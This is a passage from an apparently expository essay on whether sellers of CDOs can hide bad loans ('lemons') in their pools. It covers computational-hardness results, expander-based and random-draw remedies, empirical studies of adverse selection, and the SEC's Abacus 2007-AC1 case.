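A seller who wants to stay hidden afterwards therefore has to make both clues unreliable. The 2012 paper gives an example in which each class has its own default rate, between 0.2 and 0.8 for good classes and between 0.5 and 0.8 for lemons. Lemons still default more on average (0.65 versus 0.5), but half of the good classes have rates that a lemon could have. With 900 good classes and 100 lemons, the buyer can clear about 450 good classes and is left with about 550 suspects, of which 18% are lemons.

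With this disguise, replacing a good loan with a lemon adds only 0.15 defaults on average, down from 0.5. In the first example of 1,000 CDOs, a pool with 60 lemons would average 59 defaults instead of 80, and would fail about 9% of the time instead of almost always. To reach the threshold of 65 expected defaults, the bank would have to fill the pool entirely with lemons. Larger pools make the threshold easier to reach, but the cluster must still be more than three times as dense as before, which makes it easier to spot at the time of sale.

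The seller also needs many honest CDOs to fail, so that the tampered ones do not stand out. That requires a narrower safety margin, which lets lemons do more damage even in honest portfolios. The paper's second table of results includes this extra cost for single-layer CDOs, both tampered and honest.

### What Theorems 10 and 11 prove

Theorem 10 assumes that a cluster is hard to find at the time of sale and proves that it is then also hard to find after the defaults. The assumption applies to random graphs in which the number of links varies from one CDO to the next and the cluster's links are added to the ordinary ones. The paper does not prove that detection after the defaults is hard under its main assumption, which is a different one.

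The proof starts with a graph that contains a hidden cluster and has no outcomes. It roughly doubles the number of classes, links the new ones to the CDOs at random, and marks all the old classes as defaulted and all the new ones as paid. The result looks like a portfolio whose outcomes are known, in which every class in the cluster has defaulted along with many honest ones. Anyone who could find the cluster with the help of the outcomes could therefore also find it in the original graph.

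Theorem 11 applies this to derivatives with overlapping default rates. It requires the average rates for good classes and lemons to differ by a fixed amount, and the probability density of each default rate among good classes to be at least half its density among lemons. The example above only just meets the second condition, because the density for good classes (1/0.6) is exactly half the density for lemons (1/0.3). If both conditions and the search assumption hold, a seller can impose the higher lemon cost, and buyers cannot locate the cluster even afterwards.

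But buyers may still be able to tell that a cluster exists. In these graphs the cluster adds links, so a buyer can detect it by counting the CDOs' links. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that the buyer cannot locate the cluster.

In the main model, too, buyers could learn a lot by pooling their results, as a commenter on Lipton's post suggested. Knowing how each class performed, they could calculate how many CDOs should have failed if the bank had formed its pools at random. Chance would shift that number by at most about √*M*. A damaging cluster adds a number of failures proportional to *m*, which the hardness assumption requires to be larger than √*M*. In a big enough portfolio, the excess would be strong statistical evidence against the seller, even if nobody could identify the tampered CDOs. The proof for binary CDO-squareds depends on the same excess, which makes the outer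 security fail.

In a real dispute, the bank could reply that defaults were more correlated than anyone had expected, as they were in 2008. Buyers might then need other evidence, such as the internal memos that a commenter on Appel's post had in mind.

The paper also considers a contract that fines the seller heavily if a dense cluster later comes to light. One difficulty is that sellers form pools under many practical constraints, so an honest seller might create a cluster unknowingly, and a buyer who found it could collect the fine. Limiting the fine to the price of the derivative would not solve this, because whoever knew about the cluster could wait for the results before deciding whether to cancel the deal.

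### How closely the model resembles real pools

Banks try to fill each CDO with loans that seem sufficiently independent, and the paper represents the result with a random graph, although the loans are not chosen at random. Real portfolios could easily contain dense patches for innocent reasons, for example if a bank pooled many loans it had bought from one region in the same month. Such patches make it easier for a dishonest seller to hide deliberate ones. If honest banks often produce them, even a buyer with unlimited computing power will not be able to tell which patches are deliberate.

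The model also depends on how finely buyers can sort the loans into classes. A computational limit can arise only if the classes are neither too narrow nor too broad. The hardness assumption requires the number of loans per class to keep growing, so that the same classes turn up in many CDOs. If every loan were its own class and appeared only once, no two CDOs would have anything in common. The graph would then look the same wherever the bank put its lemons, and no amount of computation would help. With only a few broad classes, a buyer could try every combination of suspect classes.

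Finally, the model treats different classes as independent. The paper acknowledges that even dissimilar loans are slightly correlated, but argues that buyers can hedge the shared risk, for example with an industry price index. That is reasonable while the shared risk is small. In the first example of 1,000 CDOs, suppose the bank has no lemons, but a recession raises every loan's chance of default from 50% to 65%. Each CDO then averages 65 defaults, exactly its limit, and nearly half of the CDOs fail however the bank has arranged its loans.

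## Ways of forming pools that prevent cherry-picking

Buyers struggle to detect cherry-picking because they have to search a graph that the seller chose. Nobody knows a fast way to show that an arbitrary graph has no dense patch, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs that provably have none. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (first circulated in 2010, last revised in 2019), Zuckerman proposes requiring the seller to use one of these graphs. The buyer then only has to check the contents of each CDO against the published graph, in a single pass through the list.

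The seller can still put the lemons anywhere in that graph. Zuckerman proves that it makes little difference where they go.

### Expanders and unique neighbours

In Zuckerman's model, each asset is in *d* CDOs, as a credit default swap might be. (In the Princeton papers, *d* is instead the number of lemons in a rigged CDO.) The neighbours of a set of assets are the CDOs that contain at least one of them. An expander is a graph in which every small set of assets has close to the maximum of *d* neighbours per asset.

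A unique neighbour of a given set of assets is a CDO that contains exactly one of them. If a set has nearly the maximum number of neighbours, most of them must be unique, because every CDO that holds two or more of its assets reduces the total. The theorem requires every set of ℓ assets to have at least (*d* − Δ)ℓ unique neighbours, where Δ is small compared with *d*.

Suppose ℓ assets are lemons. They fill *d*ℓ places in the CDOs, wherever the seller puts them. At least (*d* − Δ)ℓ of those places are in CDOs with only one lemon, so at most Δℓ are in CDOs with two or more. Clustering can do harm only in those CDOs with two or more lemons.

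Let δ be the difference in average payoff between a good asset and a lemon. Each extra lemon in a CDO lowers a given tranche's average payoff by between zero and δ. CDOs with a single lemon all lose the same amount, so their losses largely cancel when two placements are compared. The seller's choice of placement can therefore change the payoff of any one tranche, added up over all the CDOs, by at most Δℓδ.

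The tranches divide a fixed total, so when one loses, others gain. The sizes of these gains and losses add up to at most 2Δℓδ. Since the lemons reduce the total payoff by *d*ℓδ, the changes caused by placement are at most a fraction 2Δ/*d* of that loss.

### An example with 10,201 companies

A grid gives a simple graph of this kind. Each of 10,201 companies gets a different pair of whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 100. For each *k* from 0 to 39 and each *c* from 0 to 100, one CDO contains the companies for which *y* − *kx* leaves remainder *c* when divided by 101. There are 4,040 CDOs of 101 companies each, and every company is in 40 of them. Because 101 is prime, any two companies share at most one CDO.

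If five companies are lemons, they fill 200 places. Each lemon can share at most four of its 40 CDOs with other lemons, so it is the only lemon in at least 36. Δ is therefore 4, and 2Δ/*d* is 20%. If a good company pays $1 more than a lemon on average, the lemons cost $200 in total. The seller's placement can change the payoff of any one tranche by at most $20, and the changes to all tranches total at most $40. A seller who could choose the graph would put all five lemons into the same 40 CDOs.

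With 41 lemons, Δ can reach 40, and the theorem no longer gives a better limit than *d*ℓδ, which holds for any graph. Counting pairs still helps. Suppose 100 companies are lemons and it takes 30 lemons to sink a CDO. The lemons form 4,950 pairs, and each sunken CDO uses up 435 of them, so the seller can sink at most 11 CDOs. Without the grid, the same lemons could sink 133.

Buyers can check this grid without understanding how it works. They only need to compare about eight million pairs of CDOs and confirm that no pair shares more than one company.

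### What the construction allows and requires

Zuckerman uses more powerful graphs, which Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan built from error-correcting codes in 2009. These graphs can handle many more lemons as the portfolio grows. He adapts them to make all CDOs the same size, mainly by splitting the large ones. Leaving some assets out does not weaken a graph's expansion.

The proved guarantee does not help at real market sizes. With 100 lemons and 100 assets per CDO, Zuckerman's general formula improves on the limit for an arbitrary graph only when there are more than a trillion CDOs. The graphs may perform better than the formula guarantees, and simpler designs such as the grid can work on a smaller scale.

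More basically, lemons must be scarce. Each unique neighbour is a separate CDO, so there cannot be more unique neighbours than CDOs. In the earlier portfolio of 1,000 CDOs, honest pools hold ten lemons each on average, so at most a tenth of the lemons' places could be in CDOs with a single lemon, whatever the graph, and the bound is almost useless. Zuckerman suggests that a different kind of graph, called a randomness extractor, might work when each asset is in many CDOs, but he leaves this open.

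In other respects his model is more general than the one from 2009. Assets can pay any amount, not just all or nothing, and the bound covers every tranche, including the middle ones. Defaults can depend on common economic factors, as long as the assets are independent once those factors are known. A recession can therefore raise every default rate at once without breaking the bound. Buyers still bear the losses from the recession, since the bound limits only what the seller gains by placing lemons.

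The model requires good assets to dominate lemons, meaning that in every state of the economy a good asset is at least as likely as a lemon to pay any given amount or more. If this fails, a weaker bound holds, with δ replaced by the full average value of a good asset. Zuckerman also assumes that all good assets are alike and all lemons are alike, and he does not analyse CDO-squareds.

### Drawing the pools by lot

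Buyers could also have the pools formed at random. In a large portfolio, random pools almost never contain a damaging cluster, so buyers who could be sure the draw was fair would not need to search for one. The table compares this approach with the others.

| Method | Whom buyers must trust | What manipulation remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published expander | Nobody, if they can check the proof and the pools | Placing lemons, with limited effect |
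| Public random draw | Whoever supplies the random numbers | Cancelling after an unwelcome draw, or keeping the best CDOs |
| Hash of the time | The seller, not to wait for a convenient moment | Trying many times |
| Buyers choose the pools | Other buyers | Informed buyers taking the best assets |
| Fine for a dense cluster | The courts, and the seller's ability to pay | Planting clusters that nobody finds |
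| Payoffs that few assets can tip | Nobody | Filling some CDOs mostly with lemons |

*Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* compares the random draw to a familiar problem in cryptography, in which several parties must agree on a random string. In a standard solution, each side seals a secret number. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and a program uses the sum to shuffle the loans. The shuffle is random if at least one side chose its number at random. A reader of the Princeton CITP post similarly proposed that buyer and seller use a random number generator that both can inspect.

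The seller must fix the list of assets and their order before the draw. Otherwise he can rearrange the list until the shuffle puts the lemons where he wants them. Election auditors follow the same principle when they choose which ballots to recount. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Election Audits with Low-Entropy Randomness* (Heninger, 2010) describes an ideal procedure in which they draw the sample only after the election.

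Heninger also shows that buyers should not accept a ready-made table of random numbers, because someone can plant a cluster in it, and finding that cluster is the same hard problem as before. In one example, auditors check 50 of 100 million ballots, 2% of which are fraudulent. If they choose ballots truly at random, they have about a 63% chance of catching the fraud, but with a rigged table they have only about a 2% chance.

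Dice are easier to trust than software, but rolling enough of them to shuffle 100,000 loans would be impractical. A program could instead expand a few rolls into a long pseudorandom sequence. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, defends the use of such programs in election audits, though much of the earlier work on those audits had advised against them and recommended only physical methods.

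The blog Educated Guesswork discusses similar schemes for choosing which taxpayers to audit. One weakness is that a party who sees the outcome before others may withhold it. A bank could likewise abandon a sale after an unwelcome draw, unless the contract requires the sale.

Even a fair draw leaves some CDOs worse than others, and the seller knows which. In the portfolio of 1,000 CDOs, the worst would have about 19 lemons and would fail about 9% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a typical one. The seller could keep the better CDOs and sell the rest. A second draw to decide which buyer gets which CDO would prevent this only if the seller had to sell them all.

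Real pools also have to meet practical requirements, such as limits on loans from one region. The 2009 version of the Princeton paper raises this as a difficulty for public coins. A program could redraw the pools until they satisfy rules published in advance, but if the seller can adjust the pools by hand afterwards, he can cherry-pick again.

### Using the time as a source of chance

A hash function turns any input into a string that looks random but that anyone can recompute. A seller could shuffle the loans without help by hashing the time of issue and using the result to set their order. But he can also calculate the shuffles for future times and wait to issue until a time whose shuffle he likes. If the clock counts milliseconds, the next 17 minutes give him more than a million shuffles to choose from.

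Retrying the shuffle does little damage to the portfolio as a whole. By a rough calculation, the best of a million shuffles would raise the expected number of failures among the 1,000 CDOs by only about one, from 17 to 18. Planted clusters are far too rare to turn up by retrying. But a seller who cares about one particular CDO could get about 25 lemons into it in a million tries, which raises its chance of failure from under 2% to about 24%. Using random numbers that nobody can predict, such as a future lottery draw, would remove this advantage.

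### Letting buyers choose

The reader of the Princeton CITP post also suggested that the seller publish a menu of assets and let buyers make up the pools, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. The seller then cannot decide which pools contain the lemons. But as Lipton pointed out, a buyer who knows more than the seller can cheat the seller.

Uninformed buyers can also suffer if several buyers choose from the same menu. Buyers who know which assets are good take them first and leave the lemons for the rest. To avoid this, buyers would have to choose at random or all at once, which again requires a fair draw.

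### Fining the seller for a dense cluster

With a fine, nobody has to control how the seller forms pools, but the fine deters cheating only if somebody can find the cluster. Finding it may take more computation than buyers can do, although an employee who knows where it is could reveal it.

The contract must also specify how dense a cluster has to be to trigger the fine. This is difficult in a portfolio as small as the one with 1,000 CDOs, because chance alone produces clusters as dense as a harmful one. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful cluster would also penalise honest sellers, while a higher one would let dishonest sellers plant it without being fined.

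The 2009 version suggests applying the fine only if most of the assets in the cluster have defaulted. This protects an honest seller whose cluster happens to contain good loans, but not one whose loans all come from a region that later has a housing slump.

### Payoffs that are harder to tip

Sellers could also replace the usual threshold with a payoff rule whose result a few lemons cannot substantially change. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* proposes this, but the 2012 version leaves the details to a future paper. The 2009 version describes two such rules.

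The first pays if the number of surviving loans is odd. Under this rule, a CDO of 100 loans pays half the time if good loans default 5% of the time. Replacing 80 of the loans with lemons lowers that only to 44%. With an ordinary threshold and the same default rate, 12 lemons were enough to make a CDO fail 82% of the time. To rig the odd-number rule, a seller must therefore fill a CDO almost entirely with lemons, which is easy to notice once they default.

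Investors would have little use for such a security. An extra default can turn a loss into a gain, and whoever controls the last loan to be settled can decide the outcome. It also pays only half the time even when the seller is honest, so it cannot replace a safe senior tranche.

The second rule groups the loans in threes, takes the majority result in each group, and repeats this on the results until one remains. More defaults can never increase the payoff. If there are 3ᵏ loans, each with a one-half chance of default, then *t* lemons raise the chance of failure to at most (1 + *t*/2ᵏ)/2. Swinging a simple majority takes a number of lemons roughly equal to the square root of the number of loans, and in a large pool 2ᵏ is much bigger than that.

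The tree's advantage over a simple majority is small in a pool of realistic size. With 81 loans, nine lemons make a simple majority fail about 86% of the time, compared with at most 78% for the tree. But 16 lemons in the right positions make the tree fail every time, compared with about 98% for a simple majority. Buyers can provably detect significant tampering after the defaults if the number of loans per CDO is much larger than the cube of log *M*, where *M* is the number of CDOs. For 1,000 CDOs, that cube is already about 330.

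### Choosing which assets go in

These methods all control how the seller distributes assets among the CDOs, but not which assets he offers. In the Princeton model, the bank has no such choice because it must sell everything it has, but a real bank can keep its good loans.

Suppose a bank has 2,000 asset classes, of which 200 are lemons, and needs 1,000 for its CDOs. If it picks them at random, about 17 of the 1,000 CDOs fail, as before. If it includes all 200 lemons and then shuffles the loans fairly, each CDO has about 20 lemons and roughly 130 CDOs fail. Concentrating the lemons in the original example caused 166 CDOs to fail, but it left a visible pattern in the graph. Choosing bad assets for the whole portfolio leaves no such pattern, so even a buyer with unlimited computing power could not detect it from the graph.

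Fair pooling simplifies this problem because buyers only need to worry about how many lemons there are, no longer where they are. DeMarzo's remedy, in which the seller keeps the first losses, applies to uncertainty about the number of lemons. Legal bans on adverse selection address the choice of assets more directly.

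## What performance data show about the assets placed in CDOs

Performance data can show whether sellers chose bad assets for their CDOs, because those assets should then have performed worse than similar ones left out. It is much harder to learn from such data how a seller arranged the assets.

*Collateral damage* put the original value of its 727 CDOs at $641 billion and estimated in 2012 that $420 billion of this, or 65%, would be lost. About 71% of the loss had occurred by March 2011. Senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, and the typical junior AAA tranche lost everything.

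A national fall in house prices could have caused losses on this scale without cherry-picking, so the losses are not evidence of it. The year of issue was the best single predictor of a CDO's losses. CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, and those issued in 2007 lost 84%. After allowing for what the CDOs contained, those from 2007 still lost 47 percentage points more than those from 1999 and 2000.

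### Securities inside and outside CDOs

*Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) directly compares securities that were placed in CDOs with securities that were not. Researchers can rarely see what private deals contain, but in January 2008 the investment firm Pershing Square posted the contents of 528 CDOs online. It was reportedly betting against the two companies that had insured them. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer matched this list to 86,294 securities backed by mortgages and other loans, about a quarter of which were in a CDO. They counted how many notches the rating agency S&P cut from each security's rating between July 2007 and July 2009 (a cut from AAA to AA+ is one notch).

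Cash CDOs own their assets, while synthetic CDOs use credit default swaps to copy the performance of securities they do not own. The ratings of securities in cash CDOs fell 3.0 notches further than those of securities outside CDOs with the same initial rating. The difference was 4.1 notches for securities in synthetic CDOs and 4.6 for those in both types. Securities outside CDOs fell 3.0 notches on average, so being in a CDO was associated with a fall at least twice as large.

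Differences that any buyer could look up explain much of this gap. Securities from the second half of 2006, whose ratings fell by nine notches on average, made up 9% of the securities outside CDOs, 16% of those in cash CDOs and 22% of those in synthetic CDOs. CDOs also held more home equity securities, which were mostly subprime. Controlling for the type of loan, the date, the yield at issue and several facts about the issuer shrinks the gaps to 1.5, 1.7 and 2.7 notches, which is still 50% to 90% of the average fall outside CDOs.

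These estimates assume that the type of loan and the date have the same effects at every rating. When the paper analyses each rating separately, which avoids that assumption, the gaps are even smaller. The table shows the results for cash CDOs, in notches.

| Initial rating | Average fall outside CDOs | Average fall in cash CDOs | Gap left after all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
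| AA | 4.1 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| A | 4.4 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| BBB | 5.1 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| BB and below | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

About three quarters of the assets in cash CDOs were rated AA, A or BBB. For these, the remaining gap is only 14% to 18% of the average fall outside CDOs. Securities in both types of CDO did worse, with remaining gaps of up to 1.8 notches at the same ratings. CDOs therefore received worse securities than expected from their ratings and other public facts, but the difference is smaller than the paper's summary implies.

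The controls may also overstate what buyers knew. A buyer in 2006 could see that a CDO was full of new home equity securities, but few people then knew how badly those would perform.

The Pershing Square list includes only about 76% of the comparable CDOs that S&P rated, so some securities counted as "outside" were probably in CDOs that the list omits. That would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But among securities issued in the first half of 2007, whose ratings and yields were recent, the gap after controls was only 1.0 to 1.7 notches, compared with an average fall of nine notches for the group.

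### Cheap securities or secretly bad ones

Sellers did not need private information to produce this pattern. When agencies rated a CDO, they judged each security in it by its existing rating. If one AA-rated security sold at full price and another at 5% less, the issuer could buy the cheaper one and get the same rating for the CDO. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer call this ratings arbitrage. Some buyers may have welcomed it, because regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, however risky they were.

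If sellers were only buying cheap securities, the gap should disappear among securities with the same market price. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer could not test this properly. They had each security's yield when it was issued, but a CDO might have bought it years later, and few records exist of the price the CDO paid.

The paper's main table also contradicts the text, which reports that securities with unusually high yields had larger downgrades. The table shows smaller downgrades for these securities, and no clear effect once all the controls are included. Ratings arbitrage could therefore explain much of the remaining gap.

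Sometimes an outside investor wanted bad assets in the pool. According to *The Front Men of Wall Street*, a study of the managers who selected CDO assets, the hedge fund Magnetar bought the riskiest tranches of several CDOs, bet against the rest and pressed managers to buy risky bonds. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an analysis, done for the news organisation ProPublica, that found 96% of Magnetar's CDOs had defaulted by the end of 2008, compared with 68% of similar ones. Magnetar disputes the analysis.

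The comparison is weakest for BBB-rated subprime bonds, the main ingredient of the riskier CDOs, because so few were left out of CDOs. *Collateral damage* found that between 88% and 92% of those issued from 2002 until the market shut down went into CDOs. The rest may be unusual in ways that the controls don't account for.

Sellers also had little room to be selective. If nine in ten bonds go into CDOs and the rest perform two notches better than those, the bonds in CDOs are only 0.2 notches worse than the average bond, so a buyer would do almost as badly with bonds drawn at random.

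### What the dealers knew

If dealers exploited private information, those who knew the most should have sold the worst CDOs. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016) looked for this pattern among the 18 largest dealers in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, a Federal Reserve paper first circulated in 2013. Some of these dealers owned companies that made mortgage loans and collected the payments, so they could see that borrowers were falling behind before investors could. The table gives average losses on CDOs issued after June 2005 and backed mainly by higher-rated securities.

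| Dealer's involvement in mortgages | Loss on junior AAA tranches | Loss on senior AAA tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93% | 67% |
| Partial | 88% | 65% |
| None | 70% | 63% |

The order is what one would expect if dealers used what they knew. But losses varied so much across CDOs that none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The study also gives each dealer a single level of involvement, even though several bought their mortgage companies while these CDOs were already on sale. Deutsche Bank, for example, counts as fully involved but bought its lenders in 2006. The figures also compare only whole CDOs, so they do not show whether the assets in them were worse than similar assets outside CDOs.

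Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also examined securities issued by the same firm as the CDO that held them, which that firm presumably knew well. These securities performed 0.8 notches better than others in CDOs with the same rating, but 1.0 notch worse with all the controls included. Because the direction of the result depends on the controls, it is weak evidence either way.

The dealers' own losses are harder to reconcile with the idea that they secretly knew which assets were bad. *Collateral damage* finds that Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS had the worst CDOs, after allowing for what the CDOs contained. All four also lost heavily on CDOs, often because they had kept the most senior tranches of their own deals. Citigroup alone wrote down $34 billion. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which had bet against subprime mortgages and stood to gain from bad CDOs, were not among the worst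 four. A bank's mortgage staff may have known things its CDO desk did not, but in that case the bank was not using that knowledge to choose the assets.

Sellers had one advantage that did not depend on having a mortgage business. As Beltran and colleagues point out, managers could add securities to a CDO after investors had bought it, during an initial filling period and a later reinvestment period. Buyers in the Princeton model see every asset before they pay, but many real buyers could not have done so, however much computing power they had.

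Private information may have done more damage later, when investors tried to resell their CDOs. Beltran and colleagues applied Akerlof's model to 4,865 tranches, assuming that sellers knew each tranche's value but buyers knew only the range of values for tranches of that type.

Senior AAA tranches from the less risky group of CDOs issued after June 2005 were worth 34.5 cents on the dollar on average, but their values ranged from nothing to 100 cents. At a price of 27 cents, sellers desperate enough to accept 46% of a tranche's true value would offer only tranches worth up to 59 cents, and those were worth 27 cents on average. If sellers were any less desperate, less than half of the market by value would trade. This shows that a lemons problem could have closed the market, but not that one did, because the model assumes that sellers knew each tranche's true value.

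### Mortgage securities with no default risk

Better evidence of selection comes from securities whose buyers faced no risk of default. The US mortgage company Freddie Mac guarantees the payments on its securities, but investors still care when borrowers repay. They want borrowers to keep paying the old, higher rate when interest rates fall, and to repay quickly when rates rise so that they can reinvest the money.

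*Asset Indivisibility, Security Design and Asset Quality* (Downing, Jaffee and Wallace, 2006) compared Freddie Mac securities from 1991 to 2002 that were pooled a second time with those that were not. The resecuritized ones were worse for investors both when rates fell and when they rose, because they returned money faster than the others in the first case and more slowly in the second. The paper still found this difference after controlling for all the public information about each pool.

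The final version of *Is the Market for Mortgage-Backed Securities a Market for Lemons?* (Downing, Jaffee and Wallace, 2009) estimates that resecuritized pools were worth $0.39 less per $100 than pools that were not resecuritized. For the most common types, this amounts to 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points of yield.

The paper explains the result with a version of DeMarzo's model in which sellers cannot signal quality by keeping part of an asset. The law required a complete sale in these deals to protect the assets if the seller went bankrupt. Sellers therefore had reason to sell their worst pools and keep the better ones. Issuers may also have picked pools with more risk of early repayment because tranching divides up that risk. The $0.39 comes from a pricing model, not from actual sales.

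Even if all of it reflects private information, it is less than 0.5% of the securities' value, and a market can work well with a lemons problem that small.

### Corporate loans

Collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) are CDOs backed by loans to companies. *Securitization without Adverse Selection* (Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, 2012) found that CLOs mostly did not show the same pattern as mortgage CDOs, which suggests that pooling does not always attract bad assets.

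The researchers used two samples. The first has 487 loans made between 1997 and May 2007, of which 302 had a CLO among the lenders. For the second, they used the full portfolios of 277 CLOs to identify which loans from January 2005 to July 2007 ended up in a CLO. In both samples, they compared CLO loans with other risky loans that banks had sold to investors. They measured performance by loan prices, credit ratings, the cost of insuring against default, estimated default probabilities and breaches of loan terms.

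Loans made before 2005 and placed in CLOs did no worse than comparable loans from the same bank outside CLOs. Loans from 2005 to 2007 did worse on some measures, mainly in their second year, but not on others. Loans that a CLO had bought from the bank that arranged it did no worse than the CLO's other loans, although the temptation to offload bad loans should be strongest in those sales.

The likely explanation is that several lenders share each loan. The average loan in the study was $522 million, and a CLO typically held $2 million to $3 million of it. Other banks and investors held the rest and had their own reasons to check the borrower. Earlier research found that the arranging bank kept 27% of the loan on average. Keeping a share resembles DeMarzo's remedy. A subprime lender, by contrast, usually sold the whole mortgage. The arranging banks' share fell sharply between 2004 and 2007,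 roughly when the signs of worse performance appear.

The study found no difference, but it could easily have missed a small one. Its first sample has only 185 loans without a CLO lender, and market prices were available for only 40% of the loans in that sample. The study also does not show whether all risky corporate loans of the period were worse than investors believed.

Repeated dealing may also protect CLO buyers. *Bankruptcy and Restructuring Outcomes of CLO held Loans* reports that more than 85% of the loans in an average CLO since the crisis came from banks that its manager had traded with in the previous five years, and argues that such relationships discourage banks from passing on bad loans. Arora and colleagues acknowledged this reputation remedy in 2010. However, frequent trading does not by itself prove that the loans are better.

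### Whether investors charged for complexity

*Collateral damage* found that more complicated deals had larger losses. CDOs with more assets lost more, and CDO-squareds lost more than ordinary CDOs. The second difference was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for the types of assets inside, so the contents may have mattered more than the extra layer.

The CDO tranches placed in CDO-squareds performed poorly. In Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's data, AAA CDO tranches that went into other CDOs fell by 9.9 rating notches in two years, compared with 4.3 for those that did not. Some of this selection did not require secret information, because buyers of a CDO-squared were often getting tranches that few other investors wanted. *Collateral damage* reports that between 58% and 74% of CDO tranches rated from BBB to AA, by value, went into other CDOs, and that dealers were generally unable to sell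 the rest.

Investors did charge something for the extra risk. AAA CDO tranches that paid a higher margin over the benchmark interest rate later lost more. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also cite earlier studies of mortgage securities. One found that simpler deals sold at slightly higher prices, and another found that yields did not predict which AAA securities rating agencies would downgrade.

But the charge was small. The margin on floating-rate AAA tranches averaged 0.44 percentage points a year, or about 3% over seven years. Senior AAA tranches later lost 55% on average, so the margin would have covered the risk only if the chance of such a crash was below about 6%. In a more careful calculation, Beltran and colleagues found that most types of CDO tranche were worth buying at full price for someone who put the chance of a housing crisis at one in twenty. Many analysts in 2005 thought the chance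 was lower. Low yields are therefore consistent with investors who understood the deals but were too optimistic about house prices.

### Chosen badly or arranged badly

None of these studies tests whether sellers concentrated bad assets in particular CDOs. Most compare assets or whole deals without considering how each seller distributed assets among its CDOs. In the example with four CDOs, the even-handed bank and the dishonest one sell the same loans, so a study like that of Faltin-Traeger and Mayer would give the same result for both.

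The most relevant performance data are counts of how many CDOs held each security. With all the controls included, the ratings of securities in more than two CDOs fell about 0.6 notches further than the ratings of those in only one. A buyer could find this pattern by counting, but counting would not reveal the planted cluster in the Princeton proof, because lemons and good assets appear equally often in that portfolio.

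The pattern of losses also suggests that, in the worst years, it hardly mattered which CDO held which bond. A planted cluster pays off when some CDOs fail and others survive, but nearly all BBB-rated subprime bonds were going to fail. A typical one became worthless if its mortgage pool lost about 8%, and in July 2007 S&P was projecting losses of up to 14%. Even in the less risky CDOs issued after June 2005, about 70% of the tranches rated AA or A ended up worthless.

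Older CDOs had more varied results. In the less risky group issued before July 2005, junior AAA tranches were worth an average of 29 cents on the dollar, but half were worth less than one cent and some kept their full value. Planted clusters could produce such a split, but so could differences in the date and type of the underlying loans.

Researchers could look for clusters directly. *Collateral damage* traced 5,496 BBB-rated subprime bonds to 36,901 places in CDOs, nearly seven per bond, and had asset lists for 717 of the 727 CDOs. If the 18 largest dealers had issued all 727, they would have averaged about 40 each. Forty CDOs form only 780 pairs, and a large computer could check all of the roughly one trillion possible groups. The busiest dealers issued more than the average, so an exhaustive search of their CDOs would be much slower, but comparing pairs would still be easy.

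Even honestly built CDOs overlapped heavily, because managers were all buying from the same limited supply of BBB bonds. To interpret the overlap, researchers would first need to estimate how much to expect among CDOs of the same date and type. The contents also changed by a few percent a month. At 3%, about 30% of a CDO would be replaced in a year, so a list from 2007 may not match what the dealer first put in. A dense cluster of bonds that later failed would be evidence of cheating only if the dealer had known at the time that they were bad.

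## What investigations and court cases revealed, and the rules that followed

Performance data cannot show what a dealer knew when it built a CDO, but emails and internal memos sometimes can. After the crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtained many such documents and sued several banks over individual deals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used the same kind of evidence in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report that took two years. In the first three deals described below, someone who stood to gain if the assets failed had helped choose them, but the sales documents named a different firm as the selector.

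### Abacus 2007-AC1

In 2006, the hedge fund Paulson & Co. came to believe that many bonds backed by subprime mortgages would fail. It picked out more than 100 recent BBB-rated bonds that it expected to do badly. It favoured bonds with many adjustable-rate loans, borrowers with low credit scores, and homes in states such as Florida and Nevada, where prices had risen fast. It then asked Goldman Sachs to help it bet against them. The SEC's complaint of April 2010 describes what happened next.

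Goldman created a synthetic CDO called Abacus 2007-AC1. Its investors in effect insured a list of bonds, known as the reference portfolio, and Paulson bought much of that insurance through Goldman. If the bonds failed, the investors would lose money and Paulson would collect it.

Goldman knew that investors would avoid a list chosen by someone betting on its failure. It therefore hired ACA Management, a firm that had already put together 22 CDOs, as the official selector. Goldman's internal correspondence shows that it expected some managers to refuse to risk their names "on a weak quality portfolio". The list then went back and forth:

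- On 9 January 2007, Goldman sent ACA a list of 123 bonds under the heading "Paulson Portfolio". ACA found that it had bought 62 of them before.
- On 22 January, ACA proposed 86 bonds, 55 of them from that list.
- On 5 February, Paulson struck out eight bonds that ACA had recommended. An ACA employee asked colleagues whether Paulson had explained why it had removed all the Wells Fargo deals. Wells Fargo had a reputation as one of the better subprime lenders.
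- On 26 February, Paulson and ACA agreed on 90 bonds.

ACA didn't know which side of the deal Paulson was on. The SEC alleged that Fabrice Tourre, the Goldman employee in charge of the deal, misled ACA into believing that Paulson would invest about $200 million in the riskiest slice. An investor in that slice would have wanted the bonds to do well.

Buyers could see the list of bonds, but the 9-page term sheet, the 65-page presentation and the 178-page offering memorandum all described the bonds as selected by ACA, and none mentioned Paulson. The presentation devoted 28 pages to ACA and assured investors that the selector's interests were aligned with theirs. The Senate subcommittee found that Goldman also did not tell the Moody's analyst responsible for the rating about Paulson's role.

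The German bank IKB had told Goldman it was no longer comfortable with CDOs that lacked an independent manager. It bought $150 million of AAA-rated notes and lost almost all the money within months. ACA's parent company insured the safest tranche, worth $909 million, and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO promised to pay if the parent could not. The parent ran out of money, and in August 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had helped buy ABN AMRO, paid Goldman $841 million to end the commitment. Most of this money then went to Paulson, which made about $1 billion.

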